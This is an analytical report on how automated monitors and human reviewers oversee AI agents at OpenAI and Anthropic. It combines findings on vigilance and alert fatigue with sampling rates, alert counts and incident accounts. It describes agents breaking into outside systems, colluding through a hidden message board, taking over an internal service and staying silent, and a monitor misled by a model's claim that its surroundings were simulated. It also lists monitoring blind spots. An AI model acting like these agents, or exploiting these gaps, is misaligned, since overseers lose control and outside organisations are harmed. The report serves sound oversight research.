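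For a reviewer, the relevant base rate is the share of flags that are real. In the earlier example of a fleet with 500,000 transcripts a week and 50 reviews, about 2.3% of flags were real, which is within the 2–5% range used in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed. If reviewers missed 30% of the real cases in that queue, the company would confirm 17% of harmful transcripts instead of 24%. The fleet with only 5,000 transcripts could use a lower threshold, but only about one in 1,300 of its flags would be real, a lower rate than for the rarest items in the game. If a company uses spare review capacity to lower its monitor's threshold, its reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the real cases, which would offset some of the gain.

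These experiments may not apply well to transcript review. Deciding whether an agent had permission to change a file requires judging where a category ends, unlike looking for a gun in a bag. Caruso and colleagues note that in such tasks, people who receive no feedback sometimes show the opposite effect and widen the category as clear cases become scarcer. A reviewer who rarely sees serious harm could therefore start escalating trivial breaches.

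### Alarms that are usually false

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs and reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians override 49–96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides are justified, so the figure is not a miss rate, but some have led to serious harm and deaths.

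Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. A clinician was 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, too few to measure most of these effects reliably.

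If the 30% figure were causal and held for any number of reminders, *n* reminders per visit would produce *n* × 0.7^(*n*−1) times as many acceptances as one. That multiple is 1.4 for two reminders, 1.47 for three and 1.37 for four, so a fourth reminder would reduce the number that clinicians accepted. However, the data are observational, and although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

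People might also get used to an alert over time. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to invitations to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But Ancker and colleagues found no decline in their own data for six newly introduced reminders. The evidence is therefore stronger for the number of alerts and their repetition as causes than for the passage of time.

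Other hospital studies have mostly had similar results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and staff sometimes switched the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. Much of that study's evidence is what nurses reported about themselves at a single time, so it can't show that the alerts caused these differences.

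False alarms can thus reduce detection without making anyone worse at recognising harm, because a clinician who dismisses an alert unread has not looked for the danger. In transcript review, a company should therefore record whether the reviewer opened the relevant part of the transcript, as well as the verdict.

### Supervising too much at once

Robotics researchers ask how many robots one person can operate, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it works acceptably without attention. If each interaction takes the operator a time *IT* and the robot can then manage alone for a time *NT*, it demands a share *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of the operator's attention, and

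fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*.

A robot that needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine has a fan-out of ten. Interaction time is hard to observe because an operator may be thinking about one robot while touching the controls of another. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then calculated the interaction effort from those two measurements.

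The simple formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time that drones spend waiting because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that they need help. They studied a highly automated system in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions, yet failures to notice still reduced predicted capacity by 36%, which would lower a fan-out of 10 to 6.4. With automated monitoring of AI agents, people also deal only with exceptions, so a company that planned its staffing from average review times alone would probably overestimate how much each reviewer can handle.

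The wait for review also grows quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose flags arrive at random and one reviewer takes an average of 30 minutes over each, with the times varying widely. In the standard queueing model, a flag waits an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That is two hours at 80%, nine and a half hours at 95%, and more than 49 working hours at 99%. At 99%, the company would learn of a stolen password about a week late, even if the reviewer were never tired or careless.

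### What helps reviewers

Feedback is the remedy that can either help or harm detection. It reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. The difference was 0.97, on the same scale as the average effect of 1.80, though the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). A plausible reason for the larger effect is that when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing.

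Putting known targets in the queue changes that expectation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the known targets through the task instead. In their last experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials, the students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.7% without the planted ones. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, and from 66.9%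 to 69.9% for the other letter, though the smaller rise could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these differences.

False alarms stayed below 2% in the last experiment. Becker and colleagues take the result as a sign that people discriminated better, but with so few false alarms, the data would have looked much the same if people had instead lowered their threshold for responding.

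Planting cases and giving each transcript to two people both use up reviews. The table applies both methods to the fleet that produces 500,000 transcripts a week, with *d′* = 3 for the monitor and 50 reviews. The reviewers' detection rates come from Becker and colleagues. The table also assumes that paired reviewers make unrelated errors and that either can escalate a case.

| Use of the 50 reviews | Harmful transcripts that reach review | Recognised by reviewers | Confirmed |
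|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer per transcript | 24% | 69% | 16% |
| One review in four is a planted case | 21% | 74% | 16% |
| Two reviewers per transcript | 19% | 90% | 17% |

Neither double reading nor planted cases help much when reviews are this scarce, because the monitor has to raise its threshold to make room for the extra reviews. The real benefit of double reading may also be smaller, since Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether it reduces the prevalence effect, and reviewers probably overlook some of the same subtle cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared the two methods and found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than double reading.

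A company can also use planted cases to measure its reviewers. If it plants 100 harmful transcripts over eight weeks and reviewers recognise 80, their true recognition rate for such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then shows a message that the threat was not real. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Becker and colleagues report that detection rose in airports with the system compared with those without it, but the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain is or whether it extends to threats missing from the image library. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the airport security agency collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators.

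Changing the question people are asked can also help. The prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But it returned when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. A company could ask reviewers to rank a batch of transcripts from most to least worrying, but somebody would still have to decide whether the top one justified action.

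Ancker and colleagues suggest addressing false alarms by removing repeats. The equivalent for a fleet of agents is to group flags with the same cause, so that a reviewer dismisses a harmless behavior once instead of 200 times. This requires no extra reviews, but the reviewer would also dismiss any real case that resembles the harmless ones.

### Which of these effects could occur in a model

A monitor that reads each transcript in a fresh call cannot get tired, so apart from random variation, it treats the ten-thousandth transcript the same way as the first. Workload does not affect its judgement either, because a company can run more copies. Some of the ways companies use monitors could still produce similar results for other reasons.

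The vigilance decrement is the closest human parallel to the effect of a long context on a monitor, but the resemblance is superficial. Martin and Roger's monitors missed more harmful actions after 800,000 tokens of harmless work. Inserted reminders helped them find obvious commands, although urging people to pay attention did nothing in Mackworth's experiments. People also recover after half an hour's rest, but a model given the same long text an hour later has the same difficulty. Remedies for monitors therefore have to come from experiments on models.

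Judging many cases in one prompt could produce something closer to the prevalence effect. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context, and a run of 50 "harmless" verdicts is a strong pattern. Judging each case in a separate call avoids this and adds little computation when each transcript is long, but it doesn't work for systems such as Anthropic's hierarchical summaries, which have to compare cases. Researchers could measure the effect by presenting the same transcript alone, after a series of harmless cases, and after a mixed series. They would need to test both harmless and harmful transcripts this way.

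Stating the base rate in a monitor's prompt could also shift its threshold. Suppose the prompt says that one transcript in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor has a *d′* of 3. If it minimizes errors, the formula above gives a threshold of about 5.3, and it would catch 1% of harmful transcripts. A company can easily test whether a given model responds this strongly by changing only the stated number. The danger is greatest for monitors that answer yes or no. If a monitor gives finely graded scores and a stated base rate lowers all of them equally, the company can undo the effect by lowering its threshold by the same amount.

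In AI monitoring, the most likely equivalent of ignoring alarms is for engineers to make the monitor flag less. Reviewers see false alarms every day and complain about them, but they seldom complain about misses because they don't see them. If engineers respond by cutting false flags in the fleet of 500,000 from 50 to 25 a week, the monitor's recall falls from 24% to 19%, and reviewers can't see the loss in their queue. Some hospital systems automate this step with software that learns which alerts each doctor tends to override and suppresses them. Retraining a monitor on its reviewers' verdicts would have a similar effect. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 30% of real cases, those cases would be labelled harmless in the training data, and the monitor could stop flagging others like them. Planted transcripts offer some protection because the company knows their correct labels without relying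 on reviewers.

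## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about monitoring their own agents

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how many transcripts reach human reviewers. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about offline monitoring of its own agents, though Google and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, gave evaluators non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people examine roughly 50 cases a week, but the two companies select those cases in very different ways.

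### OpenAI in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models, was monitoring about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. The rest of the traffic came mainly from custom or local setups.

OpenAI's system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of transcripts, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against its developers. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

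A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week. If the system read 30 million transcripts, it raised an alert on one in 30,000. Many of the alerts came from staff who were provoking misbehaviour to test the system, so ordinary work produced fewer than 46 a week.

If the 99.9% coverage figure applies to transcripts as well as to traffic, about 30,000 transcripts went unread in those five months, 30 times as many as raised an alert. How much this matters depends on what the agents in them could do. A percentage of traffic counts an agent that tidies up code the same as one that can reach the company's most sensitive systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later exercise. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that, after this exercise, outside evaluators estimated that about 75–94% of some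 other internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

### OpenAI's system since the summer

OpenAI's agents have become much busier since March. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, compares the running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation with the working time of the people there. The agents' total was smaller before June, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. If alerts had risen in proportion to running time, 46 alerts a week would have become more than 140.

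OpenAI also extended its monitoring after agents in one of its tests broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Until then, it had concentrated on agents in everyday internal use and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes the extended system, in which probes check every token that a model writes and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

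OpenAI requires this monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score). On 7 August, the company decided that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system flagged its behaviour, even if everybody met their targets. The hour does not include any delay between the harmful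 action and its detection. GovAI recommends that companies report the whole delay from attack to detection.

When reviewers fall behind in an ordinary queue, a harmful agent keeps running while its flag waits for review. OpenAI's rule pauses the agent if nobody resolves the flag in time, so a shortage of reviewers delays research. This is safer, but it also gives researchers a reason to want fewer alerts, because every unresolved false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

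OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. By mid-August, its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay. If the 20% applied to that work, monitoring it would cost about $120 a day. The 20% is far higher than the 1% for Anthropic's real-time checks on customers, but those checks look for a narrower range of misuse.

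OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system as four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers are activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes escalate, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. About seven months earlier, OpenAI had described one expensive monitor that read nearly everything. In the newer system, the better models review only what the probes escalate.

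### How Anthropic's monitoring grew

In its first published account, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed nine pathways by which the model might contribute to a catastrophe. An appendix covers the reasons for trusting automated evaluation and monitoring tools. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with sections on automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, and informal monitoring by employees who notice something odd in their own work. A separate report that month on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 also covers the monitoring of Claude Code.

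According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator from METR who spent three weeks at Anthropic found that the monitoring covered only Claude Code traffic at that stage. By April, the company was running its two monitors side by side.

The most detailed account is in appendix 2.23 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the appendix at length, and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same sampling rates. In the table, a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a task. A completion is the text a model writes in one call, and a prompt is everything it receives in that call. The last column, which is a calculation and not Anthropic's figure, gives the number of separate harmful actions needed for a 95% chance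 that the monitor catches at least one, assuming 90% recall and no other monitoring.

| Traffic | Monitor | Share read | Harmful actions needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6, completion only | 100% | 2 |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, completion only | 5% | 66 |
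| Tool calls that might have an important effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 25% | 12 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.2% | 1,663 |
| All traffic | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently | About 16,600 |

The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads everything the completion-only monitor flags. Both cover most of Anthropic's internal users but exclude some non-coding uses, most of which the company logs without monitoring.

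The rates are consistent with risk-weighted sampling, and at the bottom of the table the monitors have almost no chance of catching a single act. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that it had since filled part of this gap by expanding offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

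### What each monitor can see

The completion-only monitor sees the agent's reasoning and the commands it sends. It does not see the user's instructions, the files the agent opened or the results of its commands, except where the agent describes them. If an agent switches off a security check, the monitor can see the command and any reason the agent gave, but can't check whether the user allowed it.

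The agent's reasoning makes up for some of the missing context. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. This may be why Anthropic applies the completion-only monitor to completions with extended thinking. That monitor has much less information when an agent acts without writing down its reasoning.

The prompt-and-completion monitor can compare an action with the instructions. Its 25% sampling rate may also cover more than a quarter of the actions, because an agent's prompt normally repeats the session so far. If Anthropic selects calls individually, the monitor may pass over a harmful command when the agent issues it but read it later as part of another call's prompt. With *m* eligible calls from the harmful one to the end of the session, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is

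1 − 0.75^*m*.

The chance is 58% for three calls and 94% for ten, but only 25% if the harmful call is the last. If Anthropic instead selects whole sessions, the chance is 25% wherever in the session the harmful action occurs. According to the security blogger's commentary, roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach this monitor at some point, which is between the 25% for whole sessions and the 58% for three calls.

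When a monitor reads a harmful action late, the harm has had longer to spread, and the command is part of a longer text, where Martin and Roger's monitors missed more.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

According to Pistillo and colleagues' figures, Anthropic's second stage and summarising tool have to reduce roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to the 50 or so that researchers read.

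Anthropic has tested parts of this pipeline with synthetic attack transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's published catch rates for its monitors are above 80%. Mowshowitz describes the first stage's results as mostly excellent and the second stage's as much weaker. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of attack it also discarded most of the true positives. If the monitors flag 80% of one of these kinds of attack and the second stage then discards more than half of those, fewer than 40% of the attacks reach the summarising tool.

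With 50 reviews a week, researchers should see more real cases by using the filter, even though it discards half of them. Suppose nearly all of the 100,000 flags are false, and the filter removes false flags at the tested rate and keeps half of the real cases. About 540 flags would remain. If researchers picked 50 of those at random, they would see 9.3% of the surviving real cases, or 4.6% of all the real cases the monitors flagged. If they picked 50 from the original 100,000, they would see 0.05%. To reach 4.6% without the filter, they would have to read about 4,600 transcripts a week. The summarising tool should raise the 4.6%, because it selects the most worrying cases instead of choosing at random.

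Mowshowitz worries that the filter may always discard the same kinds of harm. That would make the trade-off worse, because the filter would remove every repetition of the same mistake. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic sometimes updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall, and that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review stages.

Anthropic's experience with training gives some idea of what happens to human review when there is too much to check. For reinforcement learning, the company builds environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Automated monitors check them for flaws, such as tasks in which a model can earn a high score by cheating, and a person has to decide on each flagged environment. Anthropic wrote in its August post that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and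 problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. In April, it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and removed them until they were fixed.

In some cases, reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It did not publish how often reviewers made this mistake, and judging a training task differs from judging an agent's transcript. Still, by Anthropic's own account, human review failed to keep up with automated output, and the company solved the immediate problem by stopping that output for a month. A company could also pause its agents, but this would be much more disruptive if most of its research depended on them.

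### Reading everything or sampling in tiers

The table below sets OpenAI's system of March beside Anthropic's of August. OpenAI's weekly figure is an average over five months.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months | About 30,000 agents at any one time |
| Share read | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with full context | From 0.02% to 100%, depending on the traffic and the monitor |
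| Flags | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, none at the highest level | Roughly 100,000 transcripts a week before filtering |
| Cases for people | About 46 a week | About 50 a week |

OpenAI's 1,000 flags are alerts that its system rated serious enough to escalate, whereas Anthropic's 100,000 a week are raw verdicts that another stage has yet to check, so the two figures are not comparable. The similar final counts may be a coincidence, or they may reflect how many difficult cases a small team of specialists can handle. In the second case, both companies have set their thresholds partly according to how much time their staff have.

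The designs differ mainly in how well they catch harm that depends on context. Suppose that agents write a fifth of the text in their transcripts and that any monitor recognises 90% of harmful actions when it has the information it needs. A monitor that reads everything catches 90% of all harm. A tiered system that reads all of the agents' output and a 25% sample of whole transcripts processes less than half as much text. It also catches about 90% of the harm that is visible in the output alone, such as a command that sends passwords to a stranger. But if an action is harmful only because the user had forbidden it, the tiered system can catch it only in the sample, so it catches 22.5% of such actions. If the two kinds of harm are equally common, the tiered system catches 56% of all harm.

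This comparison favours full reading by assuming that a monitor detects harm as reliably in a full transcript as in the output alone. Monitors miss more harm in longer transcripts, and the output is only a fifth of the text. However, full context should reduce false alarms, because it can show that a user approved an action that otherwise looks suspicious. The completion-only monitor's lack of context probably contributes to the 100,000 weekly flags and to the need for such a severe filter.

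By August, the two designs had become more alike. Each company runs a check that uses relatively little compute on all of the activity it considers most important, then examines whatever looks suspicious more closely. OpenAI's first check is a probe on the model's activations, while Anthropic's is a language model that reads the agent's output. Anthropic also has a more capable monitor read a random share of the traffic that the first check did not flag, to catch what that check misses. OpenAI does not mention an equivalent in its August account.

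### What a small number of alerts can mean

OpenAI's 1,000 alerts are consistent with either well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses most harm. If 200 of the alerts were real cases from ordinary work, they would imply 250 harmful transcripts in five months at a recall of 80%, but 20,000 at a recall of 1%.

The alert rate is so low that the monitor may be missing many harmful transcripts. If nearly all of the alerts were false and came from 30 million transcripts, the false positive rate was about one in 30,000. In the normal model, that puts the threshold at about 4.0. A monitor with a *d′* of 3 would catch 16% of harmful transcripts, and one with a *d′* of 4 would catch half. Catching 90% would require a *d′* of about 5.3. A powerful model that reads the full context may be that good at recognising flagrant misconduct, but we can't infer this from the number of alerts.

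The absence of any alert at the highest level is more informative, provided that recall for such cases is not close to zero. If the monitor has a 50% chance of recognising each case, independently of the others, five cases would have only a 3% chance of producing no alert. If it recognises one in ten, as many as 28 cases could have occurred with at least a 5% chance of no alert, the same standard used for clean samples. If it recognises one in 100, that number rises to 298. Recall is also hardest to know for scheming, because an agent that schemes has a reason to hide it.

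OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported, and offered this as evidence of high recall. The comparison would give a fair estimate of recall if employees noticed a random selection of harmful actions. GovAI objects that it means little if employees notice only the obvious ones. For instance, if half of all harmful actions were obvious, a monitor that caught all the obvious ones and no others would flag everything employees reported but have a recall of only 50%.

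Random audits of unflagged transcripts avoid this bias. OpenAI's October account lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation methods, along with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. But audits need to be very large to give a useful estimate of rare harm. If reviewers checked 3,000 unflagged transcripts without error and found no harmful ones, there could still be up to 30,000 harmful transcripts among 30 million.

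Changes in the number of alerts are just as ambiguous. If OpenAI reported 3,000 alerts for the next five months, the increase could come from more agents, worse behaviour, a better monitor or a lower threshold. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of transcripts would account for the growth in agents. To separate the other causes, OpenAI could run each new monitor on the same set of old transcripts. If the new monitor found harm that the old one had missed, at least part of the increase would be due to better detection, and the earlier count would have been too low.

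## Incidents: what was noticed, by whom and how late

A company can trace a known harmful action back to the step where monitoring failed, but it can't find that step from a count of alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such incidents in the summer of 2026. In most of them, no monitor was reading the activity. In the largest, people saw warning signs weeks before the worst damage and let the work continue.

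### A search prompted by another company's news

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

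The earliest of these runs dated from April, about three months earlier. Nobody had monitored the evaluation logs in real time, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Once staff looked, they found all three incidents within a day, so nearly all of the delay was due to nobody having looked sooner.

The search was fast because Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses where to look. But it missed a fourth incident, from January, because it didn't cover a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August, when it came across this set while assembling transcripts for METR.

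### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts). A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

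The four incidents comprised seven runs, or one transcript in 69 million. Even a reviewer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would raise about 480 false flags if it read them all.

As in any cascade, Claude could not catch anything in the transcripts that the first stage discarded, about 472 million of them. Filtering for internet access suited Anthropic's question, but an agent can also do harm inside the company's own network, and its transcript may contain no outside address. The clean result is therefore much better evidence about break-ins at other organisations than about sabotage inside Anthropic.

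Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence of high recall. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it designed the wider search.

Random checks are impractical for harm this rare. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 142 million of the discarded transcripts without finding harm to show that no more than ten were harmful. Planting harmful transcripts and counting how many the filter passes on takes far less work. If it passed on all 300 planted transcripts of one kind, its miss rate for that kind would probably be below 1%.

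Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors detected the behaviour reliably. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor already had the transcript, so better coverage alone would not have helped.

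### When the damage is the alarm

In another case there was no transcript to search, because Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the employee's use of AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary, recounts the case from section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the sub-agents from the deletion.

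Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the log is missing. The missing log also prevented monitors from detecting the deletion. This incident called for broader monitoring coverage, rather than the better filter needed for the two job deletions that Anthropic reported in April, where monitors flagged the transcripts but later stages dropped them.

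The owner of a deleted job usually notices that it is gone. Copying a password is harder to notice because it removes and changes nothing, so a company that relies on visible damage to detect incidents will learn mostly about accidents and vandalism.

A monitoring system can also stop working without anyone noticing. The same commentary describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 until April 2026, when the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The setting that turned them off also turned off the logging of flags, so this traffic produced no flags, as harmless traffic would with a perfect classifier.

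Anthropic had kept transcripts and later searched them with another model. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among them. If Anthropic had sent one obviously harmful test request through this traffic each day, the missing flag would have exposed the gap on the first day.

### Warnings that reached people

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, no transcript monitor covered the evaluations involved, but staff received several other warnings. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and many communicated through an improvised message board on an internal service. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

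| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued both activities |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | The internal service had failed the night before | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
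| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days later, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and by then they had long since finished at Hugging Face.

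The first three warnings reached people 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in. The failure came at the last step between a harmful event and a confirmed finding, where reviewers have to recognise the problem. OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the service in July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the message board existed or understand what it meant. Acting on the earlier warnings might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents found a new way onto the internet after the rebuild. But staff who understood that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations paused.

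OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. And a page would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June. OpenAI is developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

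The agents could also have raised the alarm. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The agents influenced one another, and some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. Their silence is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent decisions not to report, which would put each agent's chance of reporting below about 0.25%.

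### Harm spread across transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that much of the incident was not visible in any single transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. They divided the work, and one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, and a transcript of this, read alone, might look like an ordinary failure.

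A monitor reading one transcript could still have discovered that something was wrong, because agents that found the board often wrote excitedly in their reasoning that they had found other agents. It could not have discovered how many agents were involved, who was directing them or what they were achieving together. Other harm, such as the fraudulent clicks on advertisements, may leave no clue in any single transcript.

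To look for such harm directly, a monitor has to compare transcripts. Among *n* transcripts there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. This is half of Graicunas's number of cross-relationships, because the monitor has to compare each pair only once. The 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs, and a fleet of 30,000 makes about 450 million. If harm requires three agents, the fleet has about 4.5 trillion groups to check.

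Comparing every pair of agents takes many tokens in a large fleet, even when the model compares short summaries. Suppose each transcript has 500,000 tokens and each summary has 300. For 1,200 agents, comparing every pair of summaries takes fewer tokens than reading every transcript once. For 30,000 agents, it takes 270 billion tokens, 18 times as many as reading every transcript. False alarms also grow with the number of pairs. If the model wrongly linked one harmless pair in a million, the larger fleet would produce about 450 false links.

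Sampling makes small groups especially hard to find. A monitor that reads each transcript with independent probability *q* reads both members of a given pair with probability *q*², which is 6.25% at a sampling rate of 25% and 0.25% at 5%. Large groups are much easier to find, since even at a rate of 0.2% the monitor would have a 69% chance of reading at least two of the 1,200 transcripts.

#### Clustering

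A monitor can make fewer comparisons by grouping transcripts that are likely to be related and comparing only within each group. Splitting 30,000 transcripts into 300 groups of 100 leaves about 1.5 million pairs, 300 times fewer than before. The monitor then misses any harm divided between groups, so the choice of groups matters a great deal. The agents on the message board had many different tasks, so grouping them by task would have separated most of them. Grouping them by the internal service they were writing to would have put them together.

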